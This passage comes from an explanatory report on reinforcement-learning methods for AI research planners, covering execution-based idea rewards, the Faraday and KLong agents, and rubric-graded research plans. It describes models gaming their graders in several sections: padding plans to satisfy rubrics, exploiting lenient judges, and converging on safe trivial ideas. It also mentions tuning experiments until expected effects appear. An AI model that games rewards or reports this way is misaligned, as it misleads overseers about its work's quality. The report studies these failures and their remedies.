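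Kimi's tendency to work in parallel carried over to a new system better than its skill did. On the tasks that Gao and colleagues took from WideSearch, Kimi scored 12.1, while GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. Moonshot's report gives Kimi 79%, but with different executors, tools and possibly scoring, so the two results don't conflict. Kimi was trained to direct copies of itself, and here it had to direct other companies' models. Its low score could mean that a planner learns to suit one kind of executor, but a poor fit with the new tools could also explain it.

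A language model also graded how well the planners divided the tasks, delegated the pieces and combined the results. Combining results was consistently the weakest of the three. In the data-mix project, combining results would mean deciding whether the fitted formulas, the noise measurements and the confirmation run agree.

Gao and colleagues improved some scores without any training. They had a language model summarize past rollouts into notes on workflows, practical tricks and each executor's strengths, and gave these to the planner. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on finding the cause of software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on writing long surveys. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the gains. When the researchers removed one type of note at a time, removing the notes on executors lowered scores most. A planner in a research lab would also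 need to know what its executors are good at, and it could learn much of that from notes instead of thousands of rollouts.

### What carries over to research

These experiments support the similar-projects claim for short tasks. Planners trained with outcome rewards got better at tasks like the ones they practiced on, and the gains in Liu and colleagues' ablations came from comparing planning decisions directly. But almost all the training tasks had an answer that a program or another model could check within minutes. The subtasks were also mostly apparent from the start, which may be the more important difference from research.

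An example in Moonshot's report shows how obvious the way to split a task can be. A user asked Kimi K2.5 to analyze 24 hours of video-game footage and build a web page about it. The planner listed the folder, found 32 video files and created 32 executors, one for each. In its reasoning, it cited standing instructions to use parallel executors for large videos. The split was sensible, but nothing in the first video could have changed what to do with the second.

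In research, an early result often changes what the later subtasks should be. Suppose a contamination check takes two days and has a 30% chance of finding a problem that would spoil the small training runs, which take five days and 100 units of computation. A planner that waits for the check needs seven days and 100 units. A planner that starts both at once, and receives the results only when both are done, needs five days if the check finds no problem and ten if it has to repeat the runs, for an average of 6.5 days and 130 units. A reward for finishing quickly would therefore favor starting both at once, although this uses 30% more computation on average. Moonshot's training tasks emphasize independent pieces of work, so they give the planner little practice in judging when to wait.

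Summaries can also hide unexpected results. Kimi's executors send back one message each, and Moonshot considers it an advantage that the planner doesn't see the full record of their work. The summarizing step in E3-Orch leaves out errors and intermediate reasoning unless they materially affect the answer. That works well when the task is to find a fact. But in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, the runs without an answer were the sign that GPT-6 Astra's token budget was too low, and an executor that reported only the average score would have hidden them.

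E3-Orch comes closest to the kind of revision that research needs, because the planner chooses each milestone after seeing the results of the last one. In the household chores, for example, it may have to search somewhere else after finding a cupboard empty. However, its instructions require every new milestone to "build directly on what has already been done". A research planner sometimes has to discard earlier work instead, such as a month of small runs when the contamination check fails.

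Developers could train models to revise their plans by using short tasks in which an early discovery makes the obvious split wrong. Two SwarmBench tasks are somewhat like this. In one, executors explore an unknown map to find keys and open chests, and in the other they trace a software failure through logs and measurements. GPT-5.4 scored 10.3 and 10.0 on them, the highest scores of any model, compared with 87.8 on downloading a specified set of files. The tasks are scored differently and some are harder, so poor revision can't explain the whole gap. Still, a program can check the answers to both tasks, and a planner could practice on them thousands of times.

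## Training on the results of research that was carried out

A research plan has to be carried out before its result can serve as a reward because, unlike a search question, it has no answer that someone can write down before training starts. Two studies from 2026 automated this work, with one model proposing or directing it and another writing the code. Both raised their model's average reward. In one study, though, the model ended up proposing the same two simple changes almost every time. The other study produced a model that replicates published experiments better than much larger models do alone, at least by its judge's scores.

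### Rewarding ideas by running them

Research ideas from language models often look convincing but prove ineffective when people carry them out. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests such ideas automatically and trains a model on the results. The model reads a working program and proposes a change, with a short description of the code to alter. A second model, the executor, writes ten versions of the change in parallel and gets up to two more tries at any version that doesn't fit the existing program. The system then runs the experiment and returns a score, which is 0 if the idea's code fails.

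The two research problems were post-training and pretraining. In the post-training problem, the program uses GRPO to teach mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score is that model's accuracy after a fixed training time, which is 48.0% for the original program. In the pretraining problem, the program trains a language model with 124 million parameters for 25 minutes, and the score is 1 divided by the model's loss. Anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture counts as an idea. During development, several proposed changes let the language model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues froze the evaluation settings and made the final test predict one token at a time.

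They then trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, using GRPO and this execution reward. Each post-training group had 256 ideas on 256 GPUs (the chips used for AI training). Each pretraining group had 128 ideas with eight GPUs per idea, or 1,024 GPUs in all. Groups this large are feasible only when the experiments are very short.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training on the post-training problem, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pretraining problem. But the score of the best idea in each round went up and down with no clear trend.

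Even the gain in the average may not mean that the ideas got better. The unmodified post-training program would score 0.480, well above the trained model's average. If every idea that ran had matched that baseline and the rest had scored zero, the rise from 0.253 to 0.343 would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 53% to 71%. Training could therefore have produced the whole gain by favoring ideas that were easier to code.

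This experiment rewards proposing an idea, not breaking down a project. The model writes a kind of specification, because the executor has to implement the idea from its description. But it never sets a budget, orders subtasks or responds to a result. The study matters for planning mainly because a planner trained on execution rewards would have the same incentive to avoid risk.

### Why the model settled on safe ideas

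On the pretraining problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalization method for another or averaging the model's parameters over recent checkpoints. By the last round, 119 of 128 did. The model also wrote less and less reasoning before each idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning ran less often, probably because they were more complicated, so shorter reasoning earned more reward.

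This can happen even when every score is accurate. Suppose an ambitious plan works 20% of the time and scores 1 when it does, while a safe plan works 90% of the time and scores 0.3 when it does. Both score 0 when they fail. The ambitious plan averages 0.20 and the safe one 0.27. In a large group split evenly between them, GRPO gives each ambitious success an advantage of +2.6 and each failure −0.8. The ambitious plan's average advantage is −0.12, compared with +0.12 for the safe plan, so training makes the ambitious plan rarer.

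A lab that tries a plan eight times and keeps the best result would instead choose the ambitious plan. The chance that at least one of eight ambitious attempts works is 1 − 0.8⁸, so their expected best score is about 0.83, compared with about 0.30 for the safe plan. The ambitious plan is already ahead with two attempts, at 0.36 against 0.30.

The real rewards favored safety more strongly than this example does, as we can see by comparing three possible outcomes for an idea.

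| Outcome | Post-training reward | Pretraining reward |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails | 0 | 0 |
| The idea runs and changes nothing | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| The idea matches the best found in the study | 0.694 | 0.318 |

On the pretraining problem, a pointless change earns a reward of 0.307 if it runs, and the best idea in the study earns only 0.011 more. If the pointless change always runs, the best idea would need to run more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward. On the post-training problem, the threshold is 69%.

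One remedy would be to give failed code the baseline score, since a lab whose experiment crashes still has its old program. But broken code would then score higher than a typical working idea. In a separate part of the study, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms averaged 44.5% on the post-training problem, below the 48.0% baseline.

A better executor would also help. In the example, the ambitious plan has the higher average once it works more than 27% of the time. The choice of executor can easily make that much difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented them. On the pretraining problem, the shares were 90% and 78%. GPT-5 also got a smaller share of its own ideas to run than the Claude models did of theirs, so it was probably the weaker executor here, although Claude may write ideas in a way that suits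 itself. A planner paired with a weak executor may learn to avoid ambitious plans that a stronger one could carry out.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem. Showing the model ideas from the previous round made no clear difference. A bonus for longer reasoning kept the reasoning long, but total reward stopped rising. A penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas kept the ideas varied, and scores rose about as much as without the penalty. Si and colleagues stopped these trials early, so the results don't rule out similar remedies.

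Other researchers have proposed more general explanations. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward is enough by itself to concentrate a model on a few successful outcomes, and proposes a correction based on how probable each outcome already is. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems from which a model has little left to learn. That explanation fits this experiment well, because the model trained on a single prompt for each research problem.

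### Searching for the best idea instead

Si and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, which doesn't change any model's parameters. In each round after the first, a language model receives the ideas that have beaten the baseline so far and writes variants that combine their strengths. It also receives a random sample of earlier ideas and writes new ones unlike them. The search starts with an even split between variants and new ideas, then shifts towards variants.

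Within ten rounds of 50 ideas, the search found a post-training method that reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the pretraining problem, its best idea cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though human experts have reduced it to 2.1.

The search used about 500 ideas on the post-training problem, while reinforcement learning used more than 10,000. But the search relied on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all much stronger than Qwen3-30B, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from the method. Only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on. The 69.4% result came from Sonnet, which found early on that a simpler algorithm beat GRPO on this problem and then tuned that algorithm's settings. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the winning ideas also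 work at larger scales.

It is also possible to train for the best result directly. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, replaced the average reward with

log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the highest rewards. In the example above, this objective prefers the ambitious plan once β exceeds about 0.8. For each problem, they trained an open model on 25,600 attempts, many of which started from earlier solutions. In a competition to write fast GPU code, their method produced a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, while the best human entry took 1,371.

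But they train each model for a single problem and need only one good solution from it. A lab that wants a planner needs good plans for projects it hasn't seen. It also can't carry out a months-long project eight times and keep the best result. If it can run the project only once, the average is the right measure, and in the example it should choose the safe plan. The best result matters more for pilot experiments, which a lab can easily repeat. A planner should therefore choose riskier plans for pilots than for the full run, and training on either objective alone wouldn't teach it to do that.

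### Training a small model to direct a larger one

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday to manage an entire small research project. Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Its executor is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which runs on GPT-5.5, a model with about five trillion parameters by one estimate. Faraday can run commands and read files, but its instructions forbid it to write code.

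The training tasks, called Replica, come from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. Each task removes one figure of results from a paper, and the agent must reproduce it by running real experiments. There are 242 training tasks from machine learning papers and 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. The agent has one hour and one-seventh of a GPU. Many of the original experiments were far too large to run within those limits, so the agent has to decide which smaller experiment would still test the paper's claim.

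A high score requires more than a figure that looks right. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. A GPT-5.5 judge then inspects the code and the record of the agent's work, and can rerun the experiments. It scores how closely the agent's figure matches the missing one, whether the results support the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its resources, and whether the agent was honest. The reward is the average of these scores.

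For one task, the missing figure compared two versions of a recurrent network with different internal connections. The rubric suggested half marks for implementation if an agent used the same network twice and changed only a setting, so this shortcut would lose marks even if it produced a plausible curve.

This reward is for overall conduct, which includes splitting the project, because Faraday decides what to delegate. The coding agent sees neither the task nor Faraday's notes, so each request has to supply the context it needs, including the available hardware and time. But Falck and colleagues had already chosen a general way of splitting the work by instructing Faraday to plan first and then make many small requests, each with one clear result.

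The system began using the judge's turn-by-turn weights only late in training, and it scales them so that the total credit stays the same. If three equally long turns have weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 and the rollout's advantage is +1, the turns receive +2, +0.5 and +0.5. The judge gave more weight to turns in the early and middle parts of a rollout, and to turns that delegated work to the coding agent. This suggests that training put extra emphasis on decisions like those a planner makes.

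### What Faraday learned

The most informative comparison is with the same model before training, given the same instructions and coding agent. The untrained model and its coding agent scored lowest of all the systems tested, below GPT-5.5 working alone, so poor direction made a strong coding agent's results worse. After training, Faraday scored higher than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and on 60% of the test tasks. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Because neither the coding agent nor the instructions changed, the improvement over the untrained model must come from reinforcement learning.

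Two further experiments removed parts of the method. In one, training without turn weights collapsed about 50 updates after starting from a late checkpoint. Faraday had already completed 490 of its 659 updates with credit spread evenly, so the weights may matter mainly for keeping long training stable. In the other, the small model had to write all the code itself. It learned more slowly, even with twice as much time per task, and its training collapsed after about 300 updates. Delegating clearly helped, although some of the benefit must have come from having a much better programmer.

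Falck and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt could give GPT-5.5 the same advantage. Over 24 rounds, GPT-5.5 attempted ten tasks eight times each, and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the prompt after reading the attempts and the judge's comments. The final prompt barely improved the score. In it, Opus described common failures, such as submitting with more than 40 minutes of the hour unused, and wrote that the instruction to use the whole budget was the rule most often ignored. Including the rule in the prompt was evidently not enough to make GPT-5.5 follow it. This is some of the best evidence that training can teach project-management habits that instructions can't, although a different way of rewriting the prompt might have worked better.

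In one of Faraday's attempts, the coding agent couldn't get a small network to learn and tried to set its connections by hand instead. Faraday stopped it and devised a training procedure that worked. Such decisions are part of a planner's job, since the hand-built network would have produced the expected curve without testing whether a network could learn it. In another attempt, Faraday repeated each measurement five times, while GPT-5.5's best attempt measured each point once. Falck and colleagues picked these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so they don't show its typical behavior.

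### Whether the judge recognizes good research

Unlike its competitors, Faraday was trained on this judge's scores, so part of its lead could come from learning what the judge scores highly. To check the judge, Falck and colleagues paid researchers with completed or ongoing PhDs to rank attempts at ten tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Two rankings with agreement τ put a fraction (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs of attempts in the same order.

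| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and a human | 0.19 | 60% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge and itself, graded again | 0.66 | 83% |

Sixty percent is not much better than chance. But the researchers chose these ten tasks because their judge disagreed strongly with a simpler judge, so agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher. The human rankings also differed a lot from each other, which limits how well any judge could match them. Where the two judges disagreed on a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but this preference was not statistically significant.

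The gap between 60% and 83% is the more worrying result for training. The judge's scores are fairly consistent, so many of its disagreements with people must be consistent too. If they were mostly random, regrading an attempt would often change its ranking. Averaging several gradings removes random errors but not consistent ones, which a model can learn to exploit.

A second comparison is more reassuring. Falck and colleagues selected attempts in which the judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both competitors, on a scale from 0 to 1. People ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, against about 14 expected by chance. So the judge's large leads usually reflect something people also value. The comparison leaves out the many tasks on which the scores were close, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

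Researchers who wrote four of the papers also looked at Faraday's replications. They praised several details but found some of the simplifications unhelpful, with one writing that "the problem selected is probably too easy". Choosing how far to shrink an experiment is a budget decision, and this researcher disagreed with Faraday's choice.

The rubrics might also teach a habit that works for replication but would harm new research. One rubric gives full marks for effort to an agent that notices the expected effect is missing, adjusts the training settings and reruns the experiment. This makes sense when a published result is probably right, but in an original project, a planner that keeps adjusting an experiment until the expected effect appears will produce false findings. The rubrics reduce this risk by also rewarding an honest report that a result failed to appear.

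Falck and colleagues also gave Faraday 20 imagined tasks, made by changing the dataset or the claim in a published figure. The judge scored Faraday above GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. However, nobody has checked the judge's scores against human judgments on such tasks, and many of the altered claims reverse the original finding. A properly run experiment may then contradict the figure it is supposed to match, so a high score is hard to interpret.

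### Why the two experiments came out differently

The number of tasks is probably one reason. Qwen3-30B made more than 10,000 attempts at a single post-training problem, so it could do well by finding one answer and repeating it. Faraday made roughly 200 attempts at each of 242 tasks. No single experiment would answer all of them, so Faraday had to learn more general skills, such as shrinking an experiment or checking a coding agent's work.

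The rewards also differed in how much they discouraged playing it safe. In Si and colleagues' study, a trivial change that ran earned nearly as much as an excellent one, while Faraday's judge deducted marks for experiments that were simpler than they needed to be.

When code crashed, Faraday could also read the error, request a correction and try again within the same hour, whereas Qwen3-30B never received the error message after submitting an idea. The ability to recover from errors makes ambitious plans more likely to work, as a better executor would.

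These explanations fit the results, but no experiment has changed one of these features while keeping the others fixed. The two teams also used different models, executors and amounts of training, and they measured success differently. Falck and colleagues report each task's average over eight attempts. Si and colleagues' training also succeeded by that kind of measure, but they called it disappointing because the best idea didn't improve. Falck and colleagues don't report whether Faraday's best attempts improved.

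### Beyond the one-hour limit

Faraday's habits might not suit longer projects. In an hour, it never has to wait days for a result, abandon a week of work or decide whether a pilot justifies a large expense. It beat Claude on five of eight tasks with limits of up to eight hours, but each agent attempted each task only once, so this is weak evidence that the habits carry over. Faraday keeps a complete record and never summarizes it, which fills its memory of 256,000 tokens after about eight hours. Longer projects would need a different way of handling memory, which might change how the planner behaves.

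The *KLong* agent trained on longer runs, with time limits of two, four and six hours in successive stages of reinforcement learning. It has 106 billion parameters and rebuilds the experiments in published papers, doing all the work itself. To stay within its memory, it keeps the paper and drops older parts of its record. Before reinforcement learning, it learned to imitate recordings from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its reward came from a judge that scored the finished code against a rubric. Its scores on PaperBench, which tests replication of 20 papers, rose at every stage.

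| Training so far | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General training | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long recordings | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitating a stronger model added 17.3 points, compared with 6.7 from reinforcement learning. The trained agent still scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 69.8. The largest gain from reinforcement learning came with the six-hour limit, but by then the agent had also had the most training. Without a comparison agent trained for just as long under a two-hour limit, we can't tell whether the longer limits caused the gain.

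*h1* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to start with short tasks. It proves, for a simplified model of long tasks, that training at full length from the start requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length. Mastering shorter tasks first reduces this to polynomial growth, because the model succeeds often enough to learn at every stage. KLong's stages differ somewhat because the task stays the same size and a time limit cuts the attempt off. In the two-hour stage, the agent therefore practices only the beginning of a project. That stage rewards code that is ready early and could discourage careful preparation that would help in the tenth hour.

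Reinforcement learning helped little outside paper replication. After training, the agent fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304. It completed 8 of 48 difficult terminal tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

KLong's reward, like Faraday's, scores the project as a whole and does not separately score how the agent split it. The agent also gets less practice in planning than its long runs suggest. The surrounding software requires it to read the paper and stops it from ending the run early, so the developers have already made some of the decisions about what order to work in and when to finish.

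## Rewarding plans that satisfy rubrics drawn from published papers

Faraday and the KLong agent had to finish their experiments before a judge could score them. If a lab scored only the plan, each rollout would take only as long as writing and grading a page of text. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a planner this way in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had in mind an advisor who reads a student's plan and points out its faults before the student starts work. Since no advisor could read all the plans that training requires, they took the grading criteria from published papers and had a language model apply them.

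### From a paper to a score

One of their test goals comes from a paper about the documentation of software tools. Language models learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, which was written for people and is often incomplete or wrong. The goal was to design a fully automated system that improves the documentation by learning from how language models use the tools. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model, read the paper and wrote this goal, a rubric and a reference solution that summarizes what the researchers did. It wrote up to three such sets for each paper, with 15 criteria in each rubric. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then cut each rubric to ten criteria and picked the best set.

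The planner sees only the goal. About half of the criteria check requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. The rest check features the goal doesn't mention, such as trying the tools in many different ways or stopping once successive versions of the documentation hardly differ.

The grader is a frozen copy of the planner from before training. It can grade plans better than it could write them because it also receives the rubric and the reference solution. It starts by listing the plan's weaknesses, since Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run themselves were otherwise too lenient. For each criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which cover matters like sufficient detail, good reasons and reasonable cost. The plan meets the criterion only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is

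reward = criteria met / number of criteria − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers around it, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets six of ten criteria earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long. The model's reasoning before the plan doesn't count towards the limit. In early experiments without this rule, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan touches on more criteria and model judges tend to favor length.

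The planner, a version of Qwen3-30B, trained with GRPO on 6,872 goals from papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences, writing eight plans per goal. On the documentation goal, three stronger models judged how many of the ten criteria each plan met.

| Judge | Untrained planner | Trained planner | GPT-5-Thinking's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 2 | 5 | 3 |
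| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The untrained planner's system only recorded what happened when models used the tools. The trained planner added a small model that tries the tools out, and all three judges agreed that this met a criterion about trial and error.

### What experts thought of the plans

To find out whether people agreed, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. The experts compared plans from the trained and untrained planners for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal and 45 minutes for each comparison.

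| Question | Trained plan preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall to a graduate student carrying it out | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sounder tests of the hypotheses | 72.5% |
| Clearer about what to do, how and why | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless work and complexity | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, the trained planner won 31 comparisons and lost two. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained planner's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals. The experts gave their preferences before they saw the rubric, so they weren't just applying the grader's criteria. This is good evidence that training improved the written plans. But nobody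 carried out the plans, and ideas that look better on paper can lose that advantage once someone runs the experiments.

The two losses matter more for a planner that delegates than for a researcher looking for ideas. The loss on clarity is small, but an executor may have only the project's specification to work from, and one missing detail, such as a learning rate, can reverse the result of a pilot run.

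The loss on feasibility is larger. The grader assesses the resources needed for each criterion separately and never adds them up, which may partly explain the larger loss. Suppose a new data mix would save 10 units of computation, and the plan for finding it includes eight checks that take 1.5 units each. A grader could accept every check because 1.5 units is small compared with 10, but together the checks take 12 units, which is 2 more than the new mix saves.

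Goel and colleagues point out that a researcher can leave out the unnecessary steps. An executor that follows instructions literally would carry them all out, and deciding which checks a project can do without is part of the planner's job. The experts' overall scores partly account for this, since the experts rated how useful the plan would be to an average graduate student. But even a score of 8 means the student would need "some further human insight", which an automated executor may not have.

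Including cost among the guidelines wasn't enough to fix the problem. Model judges compared plans from two versions of a smaller planner, one trained on the criteria and guidelines together and the other on the criteria alone. They preferred the first version's plans 69% of the time but found them more feasible only 29% of the time. The first version had also trained for twice as many steps, which may have made its plans more elaborate.

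These plans also break down the work less than the name "research plan" suggests. The trained planner's answer to the documentation goal describes a system in detail, down to the statistical test that a new version of the documentation must pass. But it doesn't divide the work of building that system into subtasks, let alone give each one a budget and a completion criterion.

### Training past the grader's ability

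During training, Goel and colleagues also had Claude 4 Sonnet grade plans against the same rubrics. Its scores rose with the training grader's until about step 120, then diverged as the training grader's kept rising. The training grader also rated the plans as more and more cost-efficient, while Claude rated them as less so. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker training grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the planner from step 100 for their main results.

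A frontier lab has no stronger model it could use for such a warning. Goel and colleagues say it would have to use human experts instead, which would bring back much of the expense the method avoids.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied over-optimization in more depth, using medical and science questions instead of research plans. They distinguish two causes. The grader may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

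They measured the first problem by comparing several graders with the majority view of three frontier models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same family as the grader that Goel and colleagues used, wrongly gave credit on 37% of the medical criteria and 31% of the science criteria. It wrongly withheld credit on less than 2%. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, wrongly gave credit on about 5% of the criteria in both fields. Making the grader list weaknesses first probably reduces such errors, but these figures help explain how a planner could learn to exploit the grader.

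They then trained one model with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which each model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three frontier judges rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The most common error was accepting a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them. The documentation rubric has such criteria, including one that requires a system to handle complex parameter ranges, combinations of parameters and sources of error.

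A better grader doesn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong grader, the frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they examined rewarded an answer for containing something. The weight is skewed this way because it is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong.

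The experts' ratings of research plans follow a similar pattern, with the trained planner's plans meeting requirements better but being less simple. The experts still preferred its plans overall when they judged without the rubric. The word limit, the guideline against overlooked flaws and the early stop may all have helped.

Averaging the criteria also lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. Suppose one data-mix plan meets nine of ten criteria but omits the contamination check, while another includes the check but misses two minor criteria. The first earns 0.9 and the second 0.8, although contaminated data could make the first plan's result worthless. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the plan meets every criterion in it.

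Other remedies are meant to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) makes such exploitation easier to study by planting known biases in a grader and tracking when a model starts to benefit from them.

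A lab without a stronger grader may benefit most from a warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues compute from the trained model alone. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are when it can't see the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier judges' scores peaked. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it couldn't serve as a warning. The gap can't reveal flaws in the rubric itself, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric.

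### Model judges, experts and other fields

Outside machine learning, the evidence for the trained planners comes entirely from model judges. In machine learning, where experts compared the same plans, the majority of three judges chose the same plan as the majority of experts 69.2% of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, and Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

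For the majority of judges κ was 0.297, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. So the judges are better than chance in aggregate but unreliable about any one pair of plans. Individual judges also differed greatly, with GPT-5-Thinking at 0.44 and Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.08, barely better than chance. Claude's low κ is a concern because its scores determined when training stopped, although scoring plans against a rubric is a different task from choosing between them.

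Agreement on individual criteria is even worse, with a κ of only 0.14 for the trained planner's plans, mostly because the judges are stricter than the experts. A majority of judges accepted 35% of the criteria that experts thought these plans met, and only 3% of those that experts thought they didn't. Strictness that applies equally to every plan does little harm in GRPO.

Goel and colleagues trained two more planners, one on goals from medical papers and one on goals from recent preprints in eight fields, including physics and economics. By the judges' rubric scores, the medical planner also improved on goals from other fields. It scored 15% higher than the untrained model on machine learning goals and 17.5% higher on the preprint goals, where the share of criteria met rose from about 27% to 32%. On the preprint goals, it even scored higher than the planner trained on preprints.

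Medical papers teach very little about physics or data mixes, so the medical planner must have learned something general. It may have learned to plan more carefully, to write the detailed, thorough-looking plans that rubric graders reward in any field, or both. When the judges compared plans without a rubric, they disagreed about whether training had helped. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini preferred the trained planners' plans for medical and preprint goals 56% to 69% of the time, but Claude preferred them only 29% of the time.

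Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may be "eliciting" planning abilities the model already had. That would fit the transfer between fields and the ability of a copy of the untrained model to recognize a better plan when given a list of criteria. They suggest that teaching new planning skills might require algorithms that learn from the grader's written criticisms as well as its scores.

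### Criteria that the goal gives away

A planner can also earn credit by repeating the goal. The documentation goal calls for a fully automated system, and the first criterion is that the system must be fully automated. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. They gave a language model each question and its rubric and asked which criteria it could infer directly from the question. It picked out 31.29% of the criteria for the machine learning goals that Goel and colleagues collected.

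Wang and colleagues reduce leakage by drawing the question from a paper's goal and background, and basing the criteria on a reference plan drawn from its method and experimental design. A model ranks possible criteria by their importance to that plan and keeps the top ten. Their collection covers 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics, and has a leakage rate of 3.73%.

Lower leakage isn't always better. A plan that ignores a stated requirement has failed, and the experts noticed that the untrained planner often ignored such requirements. The guidelines also require details of how a plan will meet each criterion, so repeating the goal shouldn't earn credit if the grader applies them correctly. A criterion that nobody could infer from the question may reflect one research team's choice among several good ones, so very low leakage can make a rubric less fair to plans that take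 another route.

PaperGym uses each rubric in two stages of training. In the first stage, self-distillation, the planner writes a plan without the rubric. A copy of the planner that has the rubric then computes probabilities for each next token, and the planner learns to match them. This gives feedback on every token instead of one score per plan. The second stage is GRPO, with the plan's rubric score as the reward. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

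| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 29.7 | 33.7 |
| Imitating the reference plans | 23.1 | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 25.3 | 32.1 | 35.8 |
| GRPO only | 22.5 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Self-distillation, then GRPO | 27.8 | 34.8 | 38.6 |

The combination also had more training than either stage alone, but reversing the order of the stages lowered scores by one to two points, so the order seems to matter too. GRPO alone hardly helped the smallest model. Wang and colleagues suggest that all its plans were weak, so the differences within a group were mostly noise.

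Goel and colleagues found that training their four-billion-parameter planner to imitate reference solutions made its plans worse. The planner met 12.0% of criteria before training, 3.4% after imitation and 29.7% after reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained version copied the style of the solutions but neglected even explicit requirements.

Only model judges measured PaperGym's gains. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the criteria, measured the leakage and scored the benchmarks, so any bias it has could affect all three. In a separate comparison by three model judges, including DeepSeek, the second training stage, GRPO, had mixed effects on the smallest model. The judges preferred its plans to the untrained model's 73.6% of the time after self-distillation alone, but 68.2% of the time after GRPO was added, even though its rubric score on the same goals had risen. Its win rate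 rose from 63.2% to 80.0% on novelty, but fell from 72.0% to 62.1% on scientific soundness and from 71.9% to 66.3% on clear and feasible execution. Wang and colleagues attribute the declines partly to reward hacking, because the model wrote longer plans to match more criteria. As in the study with human experts, plans became harder to carry out as they satisfied more of the rubric.

### Whether a published method is a fair standard

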